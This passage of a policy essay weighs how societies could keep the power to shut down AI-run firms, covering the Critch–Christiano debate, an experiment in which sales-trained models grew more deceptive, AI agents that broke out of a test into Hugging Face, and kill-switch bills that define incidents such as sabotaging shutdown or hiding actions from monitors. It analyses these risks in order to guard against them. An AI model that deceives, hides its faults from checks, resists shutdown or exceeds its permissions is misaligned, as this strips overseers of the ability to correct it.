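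Critch replied that the danger comes early, while countries are still competing for position. Within one country, a business culture focused only on output makes the economy slightly faster. Each gain is too small to alarm a regulator, but together the gains threaten a rival country, which then tolerates the same culture at home. He did not say how large the gains would be, and Christiano kept asking why such firms would win.

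Their disagreement is about whether relying on automated firms is dangerous. It doesn't undermine the premise that people will come to depend on them, because firms that serve people well also automate, and people come to rely on those firms too. If Christiano is right, people may lose the power to stop such firms but would have no reason to use it.

### Good results with a hidden fault

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI to win customers makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A larger model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that won. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience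 had thought.

With this second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. On social media, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests, while the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, and only disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

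They also showed Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company that looked only at customers' choices would have concluded that its product had improved.

Success and dishonesty were only loosely linked, however. Qwen's sales barely improved, yet its misrepresentation rose by 40% or more. The dishonesty was also easy to find. El and Zou had another AI model compare each message with the original product description, biography or article, and people confirmed that its judgements were accurate. The experiment supports the claim that measured results can improve as conduct worsens, but it doesn't show how long this could go unnoticed when someone is checking.

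A problem can stay hidden for long only if people have nothing reliable to check against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, though it suggests that studies following the same institutions over time might catch the trend sooner. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* is a coherent but so far hypothetical account of how a fault could stay hidden in this way for years.

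### Why an honest manager might not warn the board

Christiano asked Critch why, in the Production Web scenario, software that runs a company and is aligned with its shareholders wouldn't warn the board about where things are heading. The catastrophe would ruin the shareholders too, so an honest manager would seek their help in avoiding it. Such a warning could make the problem visible years earlier.

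Critch answered that the board would already have told the software to stop checking in. In his scenario, the directors at first meet with the software regularly and correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors ask for fewer of them. The software may warn that it will then follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

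Christiano did not accept that this software was aligned. He considers it a central example of misalignment when a manager keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants, or behaves well only when someone can check. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. Even a system that is 0.9999 aligned could lose nearly all of its alignment if small errors compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This applies only if nobody corrects the errors, and a manager that detected its own drift could alert the board.

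Another participant in the discussion thought the two men were imagining different meetings. If one team can check the software in a couple of days, the software is probably only slightly off course, and a law requiring every company to run such checks would slow companies little. If a check takes a large part of the effort of training the software, Christiano's description fits better, and companies will be strongly tempted to skip the check.

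There is evidence that checks can also become useless while they continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at the leading AI companies review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other agents have looked at it.

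In Critch's account, the directors hear a warning and overrule it because their competitors won't wait. Better detection would not help them much, but an agreement with the other boards might.

### The timing condition in months

The evidence on whether institutions act slowly is mixed. Congress had spent 19 months on the Chip Security Act without passing it, but the Commerce Department cut off public access to two Anthropic models within hours. No government has tried to stop a whole industry of AI-run firms, so nobody knows how long it would take.

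The dates in this example are invented. Suppose the problem becomes visible to officials in month 36 and they need 18 months to respond, so they finish in month 54. Suppose also that people lose the legal levers in month 30, the power lever in month 48 and the chip lever in month 60.

| Lever | Month people lose it | If officials finish in month 54 | If officials finish in month 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
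| Law | 30 | Too late | Too late |
| Power | 48 | Too late | In time |
| Chips | 60 | In time | In time |

With an 18-month response, only control of chips still works. If officials cut their response time to six months, they finish in month 42 and can use the power lever too. Keeping the 18-month response but detecting the problem in month 24 would have the same result. Whether a lever still works depends only on the sum of the two delays, so cutting a month from the response helps as much as cutting a month from detection.

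The same holds if nobody knows when a lever will fail. If people are equally likely to lose the power lever at any time between months 36 and 60, officials who finish in month 54 have a 25% chance of being in time, and those who finish in month 42 have a 75% chance. Each month they save adds about four percentage points, no matter where in the process they save it.

The legal levers are a partial exception. People lose them six months before they see the problem, so even an instant response would come too late. To save them, officials would have to see the problem at least six months sooner, plus however long they take to respond. Seeing it sooner may also slow their response, because they would have weaker evidence and could spend longer arguing about it.

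### Early incidents and slow construction

Many people expect misalignment to become visible long before month 36, through incidents like the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. If a scandal in month 10 convinced officials that AI-run firms were misaligned, an 18-month response would finish in month 28, while every lever still worked.

An incident helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. A break-in proves that an agent broke the rules, and the natural response is to fix that agent. In Christiano's story, people fix each visible fault, which trains the systems to hide their faults. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that crude misbehaviour comes to light early, but weaker evidence that people would notice early if firms obeyed every rule while gradually serving them worse.

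Tom Davidson makes a broader case for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues. He argues that because the problem would develop gradually, people could study it as it emerged and, with help from powerful AI, respond much better than they could today. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were honest enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

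*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes the same loop in reverse. In its "misalignment cycle", agents build more capable successors that inherit their faults, while people check less and less of the work. There is little evidence yet for either version. Davidson also raised objections to his own argument. Alignment may remain hard as the work grows more complex, and customers may prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth. He found the resulting scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on the scale that Kulveit and his colleagues fear.

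He finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose power without noticing. One reader replied that formal power can become empty, as the British king's has, although officials still collect taxes in his name. Another objected that the monarchy did not lose its power quietly, since Charles I opposed Parliament and was beheaded. The history suggests that people with real power notice when they are losing it but cannot always prevent the loss.

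Companies need time to build defended factories, which gives people longer to act before they lose physical control. Construction delays do much less to postpone the loss of legal control or the growth of dependence. A company can put software in charge of its existing offices, warehouses and bank accounts without building anything, and a hospital can come to rely on that software just as quickly.

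### Resistance without proof

Jedlička expects societies to fight back while they still can, and American voters have begun to resist data centres, one part of the AI economy. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40.

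*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed such projects. Nine of these 40 votes were advisory. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of large developments.

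Fear of misaligned AI seems to have played little part in opposition to data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and strain on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites anger over utility bills and pollution.

Those motives help with the timing condition. A voter who dislikes the noise does not need to know what the software is doing, so this kind of resistance can start before anyone can see the problem. If it slows the spread of data centres, people may depend on them less and keep their levers for longer.

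The votes are still a modest obstacle. They concern new projects, so existing data centres keep running, and developers can try another county or country. The votes may also overstate wider opposition, because towns where opponents have already organised are more likely to hold one, although Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Resistance based on local harms can also end when someone compensates residents or fixes the problems. In the fastest version of the Production Web, automated organisations give homeowners free cars, yachts and sometimes houses to discourage them from calling for regulation. A real developer could offer a town cheaper electricity and quieter cooling, which would address most of the voters' complaints but leave the town just as dependent on AI as before.

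### Rivalry between countries

A country can see the problem in time, hold a lever that works, and still decline to use it alone. In Christiano's story, fear of falling behind China keeps the United States from stopping.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to shut down their AI-run firms. The table gives invented losses for one of them, including the risk from misaligned firms and the risk of falling behind.

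| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 10 | 40 |
| Country continues | 15 | 25 |

Both countries do best if both stop. But a country that stops alone loses 40, which is worse than the 25 it loses if neither stops. With these numbers, it should stop only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. So two governments that fully understand the danger could both continue because neither trusts the other enough to stop. If the country lost only 5 by continuing after its rival had stopped, even complete trust would not give it enough reason to stop, and an agreement would also need penalties for cheating.

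Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. One participant in the discussion with Critch argued similarly that the great powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats far smaller than human extinction. The participant added that these powers could accept a large economic loss and still stay ahead of everyone else.

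Verification is the weak point. In the scenario Davidson wrote to challenge his own view, one country's AI cannot trust the other's without inspecting its code and training data, and neither country will admit an inspector that might pass on secrets. A reader added that even willing partners have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. In 2021, Critch estimated, as a personal judgement, a chance of at least 10% that a race between cultures ends in human extinction this century. The heads of the largest AI companies have said that none of them can slow down alone, which is better evidence of the problem than Critch's estimate, though they had a commercial interest in saying so.

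Rivalry also makes the timing condition harder to meet. A joint shutdown cannot begin until both governments believe the evidence, so the problem counts as visible only once the second is convinced. Suppose one government is convinced in month 36 and the other in month 42. Even a six-month response would end in month 48, just as they lose the power lever. Negotiations would delay the shutdown further, and the lever has to work in both countries.

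### Slow and fast scenarios

Christiano thought his story would change a great deal depending on how fast events moved. Going from a slightly strange world to one transformed beyond recognition might take three months, three years or 30 years, and he guessed between three and 30. He found the fast versions much more frightening because people in the slow ones would have time to solve the problem.

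To make this more precise with the invented dates, suppose the firms, the growth of dependence and the first visible harm all speed up or slow down together, while officials always need 18 months to respond.

| Pace | Problem visible | Response finished | Law lost | Power lost | Chips lost | Levers that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 72 | 90 | 60 | 96 | 120 | Power and chips |
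| Original speed | 36 | 54 | 30 | 48 | 60 | Chips |
| Double speed | 18 | 36 | 15 | 24 | 30 | None |

If change is slower, people still have the power lever when they see the problem, because 18 months is a smaller share of the total time. They still lose the legal levers before that point. If hidden harm is the main difficulty, a slower pace means more years pass before people suspect anything.

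In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and builders start work on the organisations' mines and defended factories within six months. Government agencies notice, but they move more slowly than they would against a pandemic because the organisations seem to be doing good. An 18-month response that began in month 6 would finish at the end of the second year, after factories that build more factories have begun to spread across the Earth. Nothing in the present economy supports construction this fast, so the story illustrates the danger of a slow response but doesn't show that such speed is likely.

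One advantage of a sudden takeover of the economy is that a government able to act within days might find it less damaging to reverse than a gradual one. After a few months of automation, the former managers are still looking for work, the manual valves are still in place and most customers remember how they coped before. After 30 years, hardly anyone who once ran a company without the software is still working.

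## Proposals to keep the levers usable

A shutdown does least damage while the people who ran things without AI are still at work, so it is best to prepare for one before anyone needs it. A proposal can help meet the timing condition in three ways. It can take effect before officials see a problem, so that V no longer matters. It can also shorten R, the response time, or make a shutdown less damaging, which postpones L, the time when people lose the lever.

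Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed several shutdown laws in 2026. Most of their provisions would speed up the response, but they would do much less to prompt early action or make a shutdown bearable.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order companies to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update the definitions of covered systems and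 companies annually.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning about it.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after it had determined that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate but could go as far as a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

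A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. The request to DHS would not suspend the order, and it would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. Officials could therefore stop a system within hours and deal with objections afterwards, which makes R very short for any company that obeys.

The fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after a hearing. A company with several gigawatts of AI capacity could pay them and keep operating if Thomas is right that each gigawatt can earn $10–12 billion a year, or about $27–33 million a day. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives willing to pay a fine might still obey a judge who could jail them.

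The bill does not require drills. A company would have to maintain its shutdown capability but might use it for the first time in an emergency.

### What counts as an incident

A covered incident is any of four kinds of event, provided it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its faults):

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
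- Behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Excluding tests makes sense because researchers provoke misbehaviour on purpose, and they might do so less often if every success had to be reported to DHS as an incident. But the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not cover the event that prompted it. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. However,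 the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could call almost any internal project a test.

The revenue rule leaves a similar gap. Read literally, it exempts a new model until the calendar year after it has earned $500 million, even though people know least about a model when it is new. DHS could close this gap when it updates the definitions.

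### Whether slow drift would trigger the Act

Most of these definitions would cover nothing that happens in the first years of the Production Web scenario. The software receives no shutdown order that it could sabotage, and the companies make people richer without killing anyone. The damage clause would apply once the companies had depleted enough farmland and drinking water, but by then people would depend on the companies for survival.

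The clause about unintended goals is much broader because it requires no harm. Critch's companies pursue an objective that nobody deliberately chose, so in theory DHS could order a shutdown in the first year. But it would first have to determine what the software was really pursuing, while profits, prices and customer surveys all looked good. People in the story don't have evidence of that until late. If every system correctly followed its local instructions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, DHS would find no unintended goal even if it searched thoroughly.

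Many of the companies would also fall outside the bill. A food company that runs on in-house software, for example, would not be covered because it does not offer that software to anyone else. If it rents the software, DHS could act through the supplier and suspend only the food company's account, which would do far less damage than cutting power to a building. When DHS updates the definitions, it would also have to consider how developers release their weights, but no developer can suspend a downloaded model.

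The $100 million threshold will also exclude increasingly capable models unless DHS lowers it. If the computing cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that costs $900 million to train today would cost $100 million in two years.

One provision could apply earlier, before any incident. When DHS writes its rules, it would have to consider requiring a graduated response to "evidence of a credible risk". The steps include slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. These are the only parts of the bill that would make a shutdown less damaging, and DHS could consider them without requiring any. An earlier version may also share the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

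### Objections to the Act, and its prospects

Critics on the right fear that the government would abuse this power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warned that it could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill offers some protection, since DHS would have to identify an incident, consult other officials, report to Congress and defend its order in court. But DHS would judge the evidence itself, and it could claim that almost any misbehaving chatbot was pursuing an unintended goal. A company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. Congress could reduce this risk without slowing the response by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge had seen the evidence.

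Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also objected, saying that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He is probably right that companies can switch off their own models today. But they can let that ability lapse as their customers come to depend on the models, and a company that is unwilling to shut down its models may have to be ordered to. Monitoring would still help people know when to order a shutdown. Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for tracking AI agents and verifying who built and operates them. With such a system, the German wiki's administrator might have learned within days whose agents were rewriting its pages.

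At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, the Senate blocked a related Republican bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Giella reports that President Trump threatened before the midterm elections to veto Democratic legislation, though the AI Kill Switch Act also has a Republican sponsor.

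### The British amendments

British legislators tried to add similar powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, in the House of Commons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed another in the House of Lords.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's NC12 | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A government minister | The AI Security Institute, a government body |
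| What they could stop | An AI system, or particular users' access | A data centre, or an AI system running in it | A frontier AI system |
| Evidence required | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk | The system's capabilities put essential networks at material risk, and it fails the institute's standards |
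| Drills | None | Regular exercises | None |
| Court review | Federal appeals court | High Court, for enforcement action | For ministers to set out in regulations |

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) prepares for a shutdown better than the American bill does. It would require data centres to have shutdown equipment and a secure channel for receiving orders, and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what had gone wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The minister would have seven days to explain the order to Parliament. If a data centre disobeyed, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel those measures or award compensation. The clause gives no such right against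 the original order, though an operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

NC12 also lets a minister act before a catastrophe if one is reasonably likely, but only once something has gone wrong with a network. A food company that served its customers slightly worse each year would not meet that test.

Clement-Jones's clause could be used without waiting for an incident. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the AI Security Institute could write safety standards, inspect frontier systems and the practices of the companies behind them, and suspend systems that failed to meet the standards. The clause is the only one of these three laws that officials could routinely use before a problem became visible. Its usefulness against slow drift would depend on the standards. If they covered only cyberattacks, an AI system that gradually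 took over food distribution could pass every inspection. A standard that required essential services to keep working without the system would come much closer to addressing the problem.

Neither clause has made much progress. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported NC12, but that the government had not endorsed it. Sobel spoke in the Commons debate on 16 June, and by September MPs and peers were still asking for such a power. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that supporters in the Lords called it a "vital safety net".

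On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the call for a kill switch, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC story in which a spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC thought the government's opposition made either proposal unlikely to become law. Kokotajlo told the BBC that a national switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

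That objection is strong for a takeover that starts abroad but weaker for an automated economy at home. If software in a British data centre ran Britain's food distribution, shutting down the data centre would stop the software, whatever American companies were developing. The harder case is a British food distributor that relies on software running in another country.

The government's own amendments partly address that case. Its proposed "vendor-related directions" would let ministers order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product or to remove it. The supplier could be based anywhere, and ministers could act on a possible risk to national security before any incident occurred. Parliament would first have to approve regulations naming the organisations or kinds of organisation concerned, although there is a faster procedure for urgent cases. Ministers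 could use these directions to stop British hospitals and water companies from using a foreign model, early enough for them to find a replacement, but couldn't switch off the model itself.

In October the UK government proposed further powers to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that officials could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion. Such powers could bring V forward if foreign companies cooperated.

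Fear of losing access to foreign AI may limit how far Britain regulates the technology. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). A country that hesitates to regulate its suppliers for this reason already depends on them to some extent. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that Britain needs to rely less on foreign technology as well as build a kill switch.

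### Conditions on a grid connection

Electricity regulators could act earlier than any of these laws would, because they can set conditions before a data centre opens. A regulator could refuse to connect a large site until its owner had shown in a test that the site could shut down, and could make the owner repeat the test every year. The computers would have to stop during the test, whereas Texas's curtailment rules allow a site with enough generators to keep them running.

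An inspector would choose the day. Staff would cut the grid supply, disable the generators and close the fuel valve, then show that the computers had stopped and that nobody could restart them remotely. On Thomas's figures, a one-gigawatt site would lose roughly $1.1–1.4 million of revenue an hour. Two four-hour tests a year would cost about a thousandth of its annual revenue, plus the revenue lost while restarting. A company that moved its work to another site during the test would lose less, but the inspector would learn that officials would have to close both sites to stop the work.

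The regulator could also make owners sort their work by how much harm an interruption would do. Suppose a 1,000 MW site uses 600 MW for training models, 300 MW for ordinary business customers and 100 MW for hospitals and water companies. If each kind of work had its own circuit, a grid operator could cut off the first two, or 900 MW, without interrupting service to the hospitals and water companies. A government that feared a particular model could stop most copies of it while engineers moved the essential services elsewhere.

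Owners would have reason to classify too much work as essential, because that would protect it from shutdowns. The regulator could discourage this by requiring every essential customer to maintain and test a fallback, so that a false claim would cost money. Inspectors would also need to see records of which jobs ran on which machines.

The condition would push some companies to generate their own power on site, behind the meter. A government could still test them by attaching the same requirement to their building permits or gas supply. It would not have this authority over foreign sites, but it could require companies that serve essential customers at home to run the same tests abroad.

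A remote switch also gives hackers and hostile governments something to attack. One MP told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A breaker that two people have to open by hand at the site is much safer from hackers. Sending people there takes longer, but a delay of a few hours matters little if the misalignment has been developing for years.

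### Fallback systems and retained skills

A shutdown test would also show which services fail when a data centre stops, which few governments know. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70–80% of Britain's public cloud market, and that the government does not track how much it depends on them. The trade publication A-Team Insight warns that without a map of these dependencies, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. A firm's model, its backup and the software that controls them may also be in different countries, so a domestic order might stop only one of them.

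Another amendment to the British bill would limit this dependence directly. The chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee proposed a cap on how many customers one technology manager could serve in a sector where a failure could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. A similar cap on AI models would prevent every bank from relying on the same one. The cap could be in place years before anyone had a reason to order a shutdown, and it would reduce the harm from an accidental failure just as much as from a deliberate shutdown. But it would make AI more expensive, since customers could not all choose the best supplier.

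Spreading customers among suppliers helps only if the suppliers use different models. Likewise, a backup helps only if it doesn't rely on the same model as the system it replaces. A safer fallback might combine printed instructions, manual valves, simple scheduling software without AI, and staff who have practised using them. It would run the service more slowly, but it would only need to last until the AI system was repaired or replaced.

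To keep its staff able to work without AI, a water company might do better to keep a fifth of its operators off AI entirely than to take it away from everyone one day a week. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who worked without AI one day in five still ended up with less than a third of their original skill. By their equations, a person who never delegates work to AI keeps their full skill. Both arrangements would reduce productivity by about the same amount, but only the operators who never use AI could run the plant from the first day of an AI shutdown and retrain the others. They would be slower than their colleagues in normal times, so managers would be tempted to abolish their jobs unless a regulator required them.

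Regulators could require AI companies to plan for their own closure, much as large banks have had to write "living wills" since the financial crisis of 2008. A living will explains how the bank could fail without a public rescue. An AI company's plan would include who would take over its essential customers and how long the transfer would take. Regulators could then bar the company from adding essential customers until the plan worked in a drill.

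Fallbacks let officials act on weaker evidence that AI-run firms are misaligned, although they provide none themselves. Under the shutdown decision rule, halving the damage from a shutdown halves the credence in misalignment an official needs before acting. V therefore comes earlier in practice.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

US stock exchanges halt trading automatically at three levels. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020.

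A similar rule for AI could use dependence as its warning sign. Suppose a regulator required every region to be able to distribute food for two weeks without AI, and tested this each year. If a region failed, food companies there could not hand any more work to AI until it passed. The rule would apply even if the AI worked perfectly. It would take effect before visibility and slow the growing dependence that makes L come sooner.

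Other thresholds could limit what individual systems may do. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where an AI system works, what it can access and which actions it may take without permission. For example, a purchasing agent could have a spending limit and no access to the company's payroll. Such limits could keep a single agent's mistake small, but they would do little about drift across thousands of firms whose agents all stayed within their permissions.

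Automatic rules will sometimes react to nothing. Let q be the share of occasions on which the danger is real, B the loss that the rule then avoids, and c the cost each time it takes effect. The rule is worth having if

q × B > c

If only one alarm in 20 is real, an automatic response must prevent more than 20 times as much harm in the real case as it causes each time it is used. A temporary ban on further automation could easily meet that test because it doesn't interrupt existing services, but a blackout probably could not. Automatic responses should therefore start with mild measures, and officials should need stronger evidence before they go further. The IST warning levels could work this way if a government attached a specific response to each one.

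Fixed thresholds also make abuse harder, because officials cannot single out a company they dislike when the rule applies to every company. Their main weakness is that people can change them. Barrett and colleagues describe managers who relax a restriction after years without an accident, and companies approaching a limit would lobby to have it relaxed. A legislature could make limits slower to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring a public test and a year's delay before raising one.

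Companies may also learn to satisfy the measure without meeting its purpose, as the systems in Christiano's story do. A written declaration that a region could feed itself for two weeks would be easy to fake. An unannounced test that switched off the AI in one city for a day would be much harder to fake, and the disruption would be brief.

### Ready-made international agreements

A government that limits its own AI still worries about rivals that don't. Governments could negotiate an agreement before any crisis and leave it dormant until both sides accept that a trigger has occurred. It would list the triggers, the sites each country would close, the means of checking them and the conditions for restarting. Officials would then have a plan to carry out when the problem became visible, instead of having to start talks. In RAND's exercise, participants who learned that a rogue AI was responsible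 wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. That would be much easier if the two governments had already agreed which networks to close and whom to call.

An agreement with quick verification could also let governments cooperate even if they largely distrust each other. In the earlier example, a country that stopped alone lost 40, so it needed to be more than 75% confident that its rival would stop. If inspectors could expose cheating within weeks, and the country could then restart its own firms, it might lose only 28. With the other losses unchanged, it would need to be more than 37.5% confident.

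A shutdown is also easier to verify than alignment, because nobody has to read an AI system's code or training data. Inspectors can check that a gigawatt site has stopped by measuring its power supply and using satellites to detect whether it still gives off heat. Small sites are much harder to check, and a country could secretly keep its most important systems running in ordinary buildings. An agreement would therefore work best while an automated economy still needs very large data centres.

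Agreements prepared in advance can go out of date. A list of sites written today would miss most of the computing capacity built in the next two years. The parties would have to revise it regularly, and any revision could reopen old disputes.

### A capacity to halt AI development

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. Its researchers want governments to build the capacity to jointly halt dangerous AI development and use. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, governments would need to know where AI chips are, control the production of new ones and monitor what large data centres compute. They would also need to stop model weights from spreading and track research that lets people do more with fewer chips.

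Governments could start locating chips and training inspectors without proof that any system was misaligned. Both tasks take years, so doing them in advance would shorten the response. A halt to development alone would not stop the models that already run companies, but a register of chips would show where those models run. Officials could then use the register to close those companies as well as to prevent new systems.

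MIRI's researchers suggest gathering chips into a limited number of registered data centres. This would make a halt much quicker to carry out but could make it more damaging, because more hospitals and banks would rely on each data centre. Governments could reduce this trade-off by keeping training sites separate from sites that serve essential customers.

Critics reasonably fear that a government with the power to watch and stop most of the world's computing could use it to cripple a rival's economy or silence its opponents. Requiring many countries to approve a halt would guard against this, but it would lengthen R, perhaps beyond L. One compromise would let any of several countries order a short pause but require a large majority to extend it. A false alarm would then halt computing for a few weeks, and a government that abused the power would soon need other countries' support to continue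 the pause.

Every powerful model that a developer publishes before the system exists will remain outside it. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller sites as better software allowed dangerous tasks to run on fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous task needs 1,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. Inspectors would have to watch sites with about 37 chips after three years, and single machines after six. Long before that, they would be inspecting universities, offices and homes, which voters might reasonably find too intrusive. Restrictions on research could slow this decline, but only by controlling what scientists may study and publish. A capacity to halt AI would therefore be most useful in its first few years, when a government could still stop dangerous work by inspecting a few hundred large buildings.
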